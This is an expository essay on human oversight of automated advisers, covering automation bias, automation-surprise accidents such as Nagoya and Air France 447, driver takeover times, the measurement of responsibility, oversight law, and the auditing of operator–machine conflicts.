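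Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists commit to a provisional reading, the radiologists agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not measurably lengthen their work. Recording an answer also does not guarantee that the operator will keep it. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded one, but they still changed 17 of 48 right answers to wrong ones.

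Operators who know that help is coming may be careless in their first look. In 2020, Emma Du-Crow, Susan Astley and Johan Hulleman tracked the eyes of non-experts as they searched artificial mammograms. Those who expected computer prompts to follow their own search looked at less of the image before the prompts appeared, but they did not miss measurably more of the targets that the computer failed to mark.

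A forced delay is simpler to install, but the time it takes grows with every case. Thirty seconds on each of 1,000 alerts adds up to more than eight hours. Delays make the most sense for rare, irreversible decisions. For routine ones, it is better to make checking easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. Putting the raw reading beside the recommendation, and making "reject" as quick as "accept", takes design time once and then saves time on every check.

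Operators check an adviser more after seeing it fail. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey exposed half of them to wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changes behaviour more than a run of successes does. Showing failures is among the easiest measures to adopt, since it adds only a few cases to training that operators need anyway. Many introductions to an adviser show it succeeding instead. Kim and colleagues began their study with five correct AI findings to build the readers' trust, much as a vendor's demonstration would.

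Seeing the adviser fail in training is likely to have less effect on operators after it has worked well for months. Planted test cases, in which the advice is deliberately wrong, can renew the effect. If an adviser is wrong in 1 of 200 cases, an operator who handles 40 cases a day sees an error about once a week. Planting one error in every 40 cases would raise that to more than one a day, and would also provide enough errors to measure over-reliance. The evidence that planted cases help is indirect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people who searched images for rare targets missed fewer of them after short bursts in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Planted cases take up working time and may lead operators to reject more good advice. The system must also reveal each planted case before anybody acts on it.

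Whether accountability helps depends on what people are accountable for. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Making students accountable for other parts of the task, such as how well they tracked a target, did not have this effect. An earlier study of 25 airline pilots found no benefit from imposed accountability, but pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more. Fear of blame can also increase over-reliance. Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, for fear of legal consequences. If an organisation questions operators only when they reject advice, they will accept more of it, including advice that is wrong.

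A second person adds little if both people depend on the same adviser. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. In the British eye-tracking study, readers overlooked 29 percent of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked unaided, and 61 percent when they used the AI. If their errors were otherwise independent, two readers who both used the AI would together miss 37 percent of those cancers, while one reader with the AI and one without would miss 18 percent. The true figures would be higher, since a cancer that is hard for one reader is usually hard for another. A second reader roughly doubles the staff time, so adding one suits decisions where a miss would do serious harm.

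The usual proposal for preserving skill is regular practice without the adviser, and The Decoder reports that experts called for it after the Polish study. But practice alone may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors in the study still did almost half of their examinations without it, so if the decline was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. What people practise may matter as much as how often. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their instrument scanning and hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many struggled to track the aircraft's position without the map display and to recognise instrument failures. Practice should therefore include diagnosis and feedback on what the operator missed. Using recorded cases or a simulator avoids withholding a useful adviser from real patients or passengers.

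## Avoiding automation surprise and unsafe handovers

An operator who has kept her skills and checks her adviser carefully can still act wrongly if she misunderstands what the machine is doing. An automation surprise is a machine action, or a failure to act, that its operator did not expect. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described the problem in 1997 as a gap between what a crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it does.

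Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that the risk of automation surprise is greatest when the machine acts without an immediate instruction, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and its displays reveal little about what it is doing or will do next. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

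### Modes and indirect changes

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to a given input. According to Inagaki, the pilots in a 1992 crash near Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, the intended angle would have meant descending at about 880 feet per minute. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner on which pilots enter target descent angles and rates in the same display, where the two look almost identical.

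A mode can also change without the operator asking for it. Sarter and Woods cite the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The aircraft had a descent mode that reduced the engines to idle, and pilots could enter it in at least three ways. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot apparently did this without realising how close the aircraft was to that target. The crew noticed the idle engines ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

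Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots understood such modes by having 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip in a Boeing 737. Fewer than six had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which would otherwise have pushed the engines back up to take-off power. Only five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available. Seven did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft.

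Experienced pilots made some errors less often. Five of the six pilots still training on the aircraft forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Several of the other results come from questions asked during the flight, so they are a better measure of what pilots could explain than of what they would have done. However, when the simulated signal that guides the descent failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display from which its indications had disappeared.

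*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports a later experiment on the more automated Airbus A320. Surprises still occurred, and pilots had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all. Such errors are harder to prevent because there is no wrong button press to alert anyone to them.

### Pilot against autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) describes a struggle that began when the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around.

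| Seconds after the go lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft enters go-around mode at about 1,070 feet, and thrust increases |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, still in go-around mode |
| 13–31 | The first officer pushes the nose down while the autopilot moves the tail almost to its nose-up limit |
| 43 | The autopilots are off, but the tail stays where it is |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection adds thrust, which pitches the nose up further |
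| 57 | The captain takes the controls at about 510 feet |
| 66 | The captain decides to go around, and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 86 | The aircraft stalls at about 1,730 feet and starts to fall |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The first officer and the autopilot controlled different parts of the tail, so neither had full authority over the aircraft's pitch. The first officer was moving the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tail. A hard enough push on the control wheel disconnected the autopilot from the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the angle of the whole horizontal tail. As his pushing took the aircraft away from the go-around path, the autopilot tilted the tail further nose-up to compensate.

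The captain had noticed that the wrong mode was engaged. He told the first officer to disengage it and reminded him twice that it was still active. The first officer did not report that he had failed to change it, or that the wheel was hard to move. The commission thinks one of them may have engaged the autopilots to try to return to the normal descent path.

Little in the cockpit drew attention to the moving tail. The tail's indicators and trim wheels were on the central pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus originally designed a warning sound for tail movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators objected that it sounded too much during automatic landings, so Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was flying. The manual was also confusing. It described overriding the autopilot as a protection against malfunctions but prohibited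 it when the autopilot was working normally, without explaining how a pilot could tell the difference.

Three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, involved the same kind of conflict. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled with more than 15 kilograms of force above 400 feet. The commission believes the modification would have prevented the accident. But Airbus had labelled it "recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. The French authorities made the change mandatory four months after the crash.

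Besides the autopilot's design, the commission blamed the crew's poor coordination and late recovery. The accident led the American regulator, the FAA, to set up a team to study the wider problem. The team's 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, concluded that such breakdowns were not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer, operator or region.

### What automation leaves for people to do

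The Nagoya crew had to take over when the aircraft was hardest to fly. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to produce this situation. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that she no longer uses. Manual control becomes less precise without practice, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. She also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to see how the process was behaving. An operator who must respond immediately to an alarm has no time to do this.

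Monitoring automation is also hard. Experiments have found that even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Operators cannot check a machine's decisions in real time if it makes them faster than a person can and uses more information. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

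Her paper draws on earlier studies and contains no new measurements, so it cannot show how large these drawbacks are. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tried to estimate the pattern by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more at any stage, or if it extended from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. As automation increased, people performed better in routine use and had less work, but they performed worse when it failed and were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

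Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold outside the laboratory. In their study in Human Factors, licensed operators worked with different degrees of automation in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator, and the expected trade-off did not appear. Control-room operators have years of training, work in teams and can draw on many sources of information, any of which might protect them when automation fails.

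Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested their claim. Their claim is about what happens when automation fails after people have come to depend on it, so a fair test has to include such a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson later questioned what counts as a failure. In many experiments the aid stops or gives a wrong answer, whereas the autopilot at Nagoya worked as designed and still helped to cause a crash.

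Given this dispute, an organisation has good reason to expect a trade-off, but no reliable figure for its size in skilled work. It should measure how its own crews perform during failures before it lets a machine choose actions as well as analyse information. If full automation saves 20 hours of work a month but doubles the time operators need to diagnose a rare fault, the better choice depends on how quickly that fault becomes dangerous.

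### Air France flight 447

An Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The accident involved both a sudden handover and misleading feedback. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The computers received conflicting speeds, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the flight controls lost their normal protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two copilots had to fly by hand at night. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, but in that time the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled.

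A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped as the captain returned to the cockpit, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable at very low speeds, so the computers rejected their readings when measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots. The stall warning could not sound without those readings.

The right response to a stall is to lower the nose. When the pilot briefly did so, the measured speed rose, the computers treated the readings as valid again and the warning returned. The warning could stop when he raised the nose, so an operator who took silence to mean safety would have learned to raise the nose instead of lowering it.

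The BEA could not establish how much this misled the crew. They had not responded effectively to the first 54 seconds of the stall warning and never mentioned it, so the fact that it later stopped cannot explain their initial error. The copilots had also received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which is the kind of gap Bainbridge described. The BEA recommended such training and a review of how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low.

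In alert design, "no danger" and "no valid data" must not look or sound the same. A warning that loses its data should indicate that it has failed, or keep sounding until there is good evidence that the danger has passed.

### Handing control back to a driver

Conditional automation in cars makes handover a routine part of driving. The car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. With ordinary driver assistance, the driver must supervise the car constantly because she may need to intervene at any moment.

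In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or doing something else that required looking away. They responded faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request to take over included a sound or vibration.

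Three seconds may not be enough even when the average takeover time is 2.7 seconds, because individual drivers vary more than group averages do. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over in non-urgent conditions, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Most experiments also measure only the time until the driver first brakes, steers or switches off the automation, which she may do before she understands the traffic. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Participants in such studies also know they are being tested, and few have spent months using a system that never required them to take over.

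UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. If she does not respond to a request to take over, the car must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If she still does not take over, the car may begin to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. When the car can predict that she will need to take over, such as at the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if she does not respond. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for her.

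Driver assistance systems do not have to give drivers advance notice that they need to take over. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance hit a concrete barrier at roadworks in eastern China, killing three people. According to data released by Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, but the warning had come too late to prevent the crash, which happened two to four seconds after it.

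In October 2025, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their supervised driving system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light. Supervision is of little use if the driver learns what the car will do only when it starts doing it.

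Two months earlier, a federal jury had found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida and ordered it to pay about $243 million, a verdict Tesla contested. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had looked down for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. He believed the car would brake for an obstacle, but pressing the pedal prevented the cruise control from braking. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing nearby.

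### Listing what the operator may wrongly believe

Designers can search for such mistakes before anyone drives the car by using Inagaki's method, which lists every combination of what the machine is doing and what the operator may believe it is doing. Inagaki's example is a car whose cruise control is keeping a set distance from car A when car C cuts in between them.

| Car the system is following | Car the driver thinks it is following | What could happen |
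|---|---|---|
| A | C | The driver waits for the system to brake for C, which it has not detected |
| C | A | The system brakes for C, surprising a driver who has not noticed it |
| None | A | The system has lost A on a bend and may speed up, while the driver expects it to keep its distance |
| None | C | The system has lost C, but the driver still expects it to slow down |
| C | C | Both are right, but C may have cut in too closely for the system to avoid it |

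The last row shows that a correct belief does not guarantee safety. A complete list would also include the driver who thinks the system is not following anything and perhaps takes over needlessly.

For each dangerous combination, designers can draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that could produce it. In the first row, the danger arises only if C cuts in, the system fails to detect it, and the driver assumes the system has detected it. She may assume this because the display does not show which car the system is following, she did not look, or the system has always detected such cars before. If the system misses 20 of every 1,000 cars that cut in, and drivers wrongly rely on it in half of those cases, ten cases are dangerous. A display that reduced the share of mistaken drivers to one in ten would lower the number of dangerous cases to two.

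For Nagoya, the same list would have included the case where the autopilot is climbing and the pilot believes it will let him descend. Designers could then have asked what would reveal the mistake, and what would happen if the pilot pushed on the wheel for 20 seconds.

### Showing the mode and planning the handover

A display should show what the machine is doing, what it will do next and what would make it change. A driver learns more from "Following grey van, will slow for bend in 6 seconds" than from a green steering-wheel symbol. A change that the operator did not request needs a stronger signal than one she did, because she has no reason to look for it. If her action cancels only part of the automation, the display must show which part is still active.

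*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used a field survey to compare two explanations of surprise, one based on individual pilots' mental lapses and the other on how crews try to make sense of changing events together with their equipment. The data fitted the second explanation, so a design that only tells pilots to watch the mode display more closely would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Designers also need to budget enough time in each handover for the operator's whole response and for her action to take effect. They should base this budget on the slowest operators the system has to serve.

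Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a closed lane 200 metres ahead. It will get there in 5.5 seconds, too soon for a ten-second handover. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 163 metres to stop, so it must start braking within about a second. The car therefore has to brake by itself, unless it gets earlier notice of the closure from a map or another vehicle.

The machine also needs a safe state it can reach if nobody responds. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its automation must keep it stable while the crew works out what is wrong. Where a failure is too fast for people to handle and no reliable automatic response exists, she argued against building the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

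The fallback will run more often than designers may expect. If drivers miss one request in 100 and a fleet issues 10,000 requests a day, the fallback will run 100 times a day. It therefore needs as much testing as the handover.

### Rehearsing failures

A realistic test presents everything the operator will face at once, including the kinds of alerts that Boeing left out when it tested the 737 MAX. Researchers can pause the simulator, ask the operator what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and compare the answers with the list of dangerous beliefs. They should keep measuring until the process is stable again, because the operator's first response may be quick but wrong.

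The first unexpected failure in a test is the most informative because participants will be ready for the second. Each person provides only one surprised response, so small tests give weak evidence. If all 30 participants cope, as many as 10 percent of operators could plausibly still fail to.

Operators also need to keep practising after the system enters service, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. A simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. They cannot rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, so training should also cover general methods, such as stabilising the process before diagnosing the fault. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

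## Assigning responsibility and checking the arrangement in use

An organisation can formally give an operator the final say while the machine determines almost everything she does. Douer and Meyer cite the example of a weapons operator who sits alone in a room and authorises a shot each time a light comes on. She knows nothing about the target except that the light is on, so she has no real influence on the decision. They distinguish her role responsibility, which is the duties she must answer for, from her causal responsibility, which is her actual contribution to the outcome.

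### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure causal responsibility by how poorly the machine's output predicts the operator's action:

human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action, Y is the adviser's output, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty about her action when we know the output, and the bottom line is the uncertainty when we don't.

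Suppose an alert sounds in half of all cases, and an operator acts on 90 percent of alerts and in 10 percent of silent cases. Her share of responsibility is 47 percent. If she followed the adviser 99 percent of the time, her share would be 8 percent. A large share is not necessarily good, since an operator who ignored the alert and tossed a coin would have a 100 percent share.

The operator's best share of responsibility falls as the machine improves, because a sensible operator gives a better machine more weight, so her own evidence changes fewer decisions. In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, the share drops below 20 percent once the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than double hers, and is close to zero at three times hers. The share rises if the machine's designers weigh misses and false alarms very differently from her, since she then has reason to discount even a superior machine.

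The model leaves out time pressure, so it assigns the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve every action as to one who can only veto actions, even though these jobs are very different when there are only seconds to act.

### A false alert in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a tank as empty when it still holds milk, which the detergent ruins. The tanks produce roughly 3,900 alerts a month, so 99.975 percent of them are true.

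Operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank was empty was right nine times out of ten. Even when an operator thinks the tank still holds milk, the alert is right 99.8 percent of the time. Washing a tank that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. When the operator doubts an alert, the expected loss is therefore about 11 shekels from washing and 748 from checking. The best policy is always to comply with the alert, which makes the operator's share of responsibility zero.

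The researchers then asked five employees to judge an operator who had complied with a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and the other three gave similar scores. In another scenario, the operator doubted a true alert, went to check and delayed production by 15 minutes. Most of the five approved of the check, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay. These answers, which Douer and colleagues call anecdotal, illustrate how an operator can be blamed either for complying with an alert or for checking it first.

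The supervisor had a point, though. In the first scenario, an absent shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank lasts four hours on average. The calculation assumes an operator with an ordinary memory who has not just learned when the tank was filled. Displaying the last filling time beside each alert would give the operator useful evidence at almost no cost.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

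Douer and Meyer's experiment with students sorting rectangles also tested the model. They calculated each group's best share, measured the share students actually took, and asked the students how much they felt they had contributed. A second experiment, with 30 students, added an adviser whose much lower threshold produced a red signal in about 80 percent of trials.

| Student's d′ | Adviser's d′ | Best share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
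|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Weak students with a strong adviser kept far more of the decision for themselves than they should have, and did so again in the second experiment. How responsible they felt roughly matched their measured share of the decision, although their opinion of the adviser influenced the feeling more than the share. They also judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. The dairy managers were harsher, perhaps because they were looking back at a known and costly loss.

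These shares are averages over many cases. Douer and Meyer caution that these averages cannot settle how much blame someone deserves for a single past accident.

### How operators absorb the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that operators absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

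One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. An indirect reading misled the operators, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had tolerated recurring filter problems and cut corners on valve tests, yet early headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

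In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software drove. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had reportedly been streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame. Elish objects that Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

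Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that this can happen but not how often. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose overdoses the press attributed to a computer fault. By the time those accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. Courts can also divide blame, as the jury did in the Florida Tesla case. Elish accepts that automation has made flying safer and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, but she wants designers and managers to be held accountable as well.

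### Rules that assume people can oversee machines

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by machines alone, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt bad algorithms. Agencies can praise an algorithm for outperforming people and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to correct it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

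A 2016 Wisconsin ruling shows how confused such a safeguard can be. The state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence.

Green's claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Some bail judges do better than the algorithm, physicians using a language model often reject its wrong answers, and Green himself cites child-welfare staff who caught many of an algorithm's errors. But he is still right that an agency should have to show that its own staff can oversee its own system, publish the evidence and win public approval before it starts using the system.

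Human oversight also serves purposes other than accuracy, such as contestability, the chance for people to challenge decisions about themselves. A parent flagged by a welfare algorithm may know that the file confuses her with someone else, and she needs a person who can hear this and change the result. Green objects that appeals are slow and burden people who have already been harmed, which is a reason to make appeals quick and cheap. A reviewer who receives new facts and has time to weigh them is better placed to correct mistakes than an operator who glances at a score.

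Legitimacy is another reason to give a person the final decision. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. A public body might reasonably accept somewhat less accurate decisions so that an identifiable official makes them and gives reasons, provided it has measured the loss of accuracy. This justification applies only if the official actually decides, rather than signing whatever the machine proposes.

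The reply I find strongest in engineering terms concerns stopping the whole system, which takes less skill than correcting single cases.

Suppose 2 percent of an adviser's alerts are normally wrong, and a software update raises that to 20 percent. A spot check of 50 alerts would then find about ten errors instead of one, even if nobody could tell in advance which alerts were wrong. But stopping an automated system can also do harm, as it did when the Three Mile Island operators shut off cooling pumps. A written rule therefore has to specify what the operator may stop and what safe state the system should then enter.

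### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

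These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, though Green notes that a token human review may satisfy its wording.

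Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override but does not say when to use it, how accurate overrides must be, or what happens if two overseers disagree. It comes closest to a rule for resolving conflicts in its provision on remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, which in effect lets either of them block the action.

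The US Congress exempted some clinical advisory software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software qualifies. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

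In its January 2026 revisions, the FDA relaxed its treatment of software that offers a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions. For example, software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. According to the National Law Review, the agency also considers time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation.

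The guidance covers whether software counts as a device, but it does not establish whether the doctor's judgment or the software's recommendation takes priority when they conflict. It also relies on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a hospital still has to find out whether its clinicians review the basis for a recommendation or simply accept it.

### Auditing conflicts in use

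An audit starts with a log of every conflict, kept in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The adviser's output, input data and software version | Engineers can replay the case |
| What the operator knew, her reason, and her judgement before the alert if she had formed one | Reviewers can find information that one side lacked |
| Times of the alert, the decision and the action | Reviewers can identify correct decisions that came too late |
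| Who had authority under the written rule, and what was done | A bad rule can be told apart from a broken one |
| The outcome, judged by someone who does not know who was on which side | The organisation can score both sides fairly |

Reviewers should also examine a random sample of cases where the operator and the adviser agreed, since both can be wrong. If they check 300 of 5,000 such cases and find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be 1 percent, or about 50 cases. Where a shared error would be disastrous, they need a larger sample or staged tests.

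For each type of case, the organisation then tracks misses, false alarms, response times and the share of overrides that were right. It should keep the same figures for each person, mainly to guide training. If managers use the log to punish people, operators will stop recording their overrides.

Suppose a plant's operators overrode 60 pump alerts in a year and kept the pumps running, and inspection showed that 45 of the overrides were right. That is 75 percent, with a plausible range of 63 to 84 percent. If a missed fault is R times as bad as a needless stop, overriding is better than stopping only when more than R / (R + 1) of overrides are right.

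| Cost of a missed fault | Overrides that must be right | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 needless stop | 50% | Operators keep authority |
| 4 needless stops | 80% | Undecided |
| 9 needless stops | 90% | Operators lose authority to dismiss these alerts |

Breaking the record down by case type may settle the middle row. Suppose operators gave "sensor under repair" as the reason for 25 of the overrides and were right in 24 of them, but were right in only 21 of the other 35. The plausible ranges for how often they are right are about 81 to 99 percent and 44 to 74 percent. If a wrong override is as bad as four needless stops, the plant could therefore let operators dismiss alerts from sensors under repair and require a stop in other cases. It should choose the case types before looking at the results, because a search through enough subgroups will turn up differences due to chance.

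Small differences take many conflicts to detect. The next table shows roughly how many conflicts are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that operators' overrides are not evenly split between right and wrong, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True share of right overrides | Conflicts needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |

Comparing individuals takes longer still. To distinguish an operator who is right in 80 percent of overrides from one who is right in 60 percent, the plant would need about 80 conflicts from each, which would take eight years at ten a year.

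Before collecting the data, the organisation should decide which results will change who has authority. For example, the plant might move authority if the whole plausible range is below the break-even share at the annual review, and otherwise keep counting. Fixed review dates matter because testing each month's results separately would give managers a 46 percent chance of at least one false signal in a year, even if nothing had changed. Events such as a serious accident, a new software version, or a rise in late responses should prompt an immediate review. After authority moves to the machine, operators should keep recording what they would have done, or the plant will have no evidence for moving it back.

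### A test for an outside reviewer

A reviewer can give the written allocation and three past conflicts to two people who did not write it. If they name different deciders for any of the three, the document fails. The reviewer then looks for answers to six questions, and should treat a missing answer as a defect to correct before the system is used:

1. Does the decider have the necessary evidence, and enough time to use it?
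2. Which measurements, from this organisation's own operators and adviser, support the choice?
3. How many false alarms does the organisation consider as bad as one miss?
4. Who can stop the system, and what safe state follows?
5. Who answers for the outcome if everyone follows the rule and it goes wrong?
6. Which results would change the allocation, and when will someone next check them?
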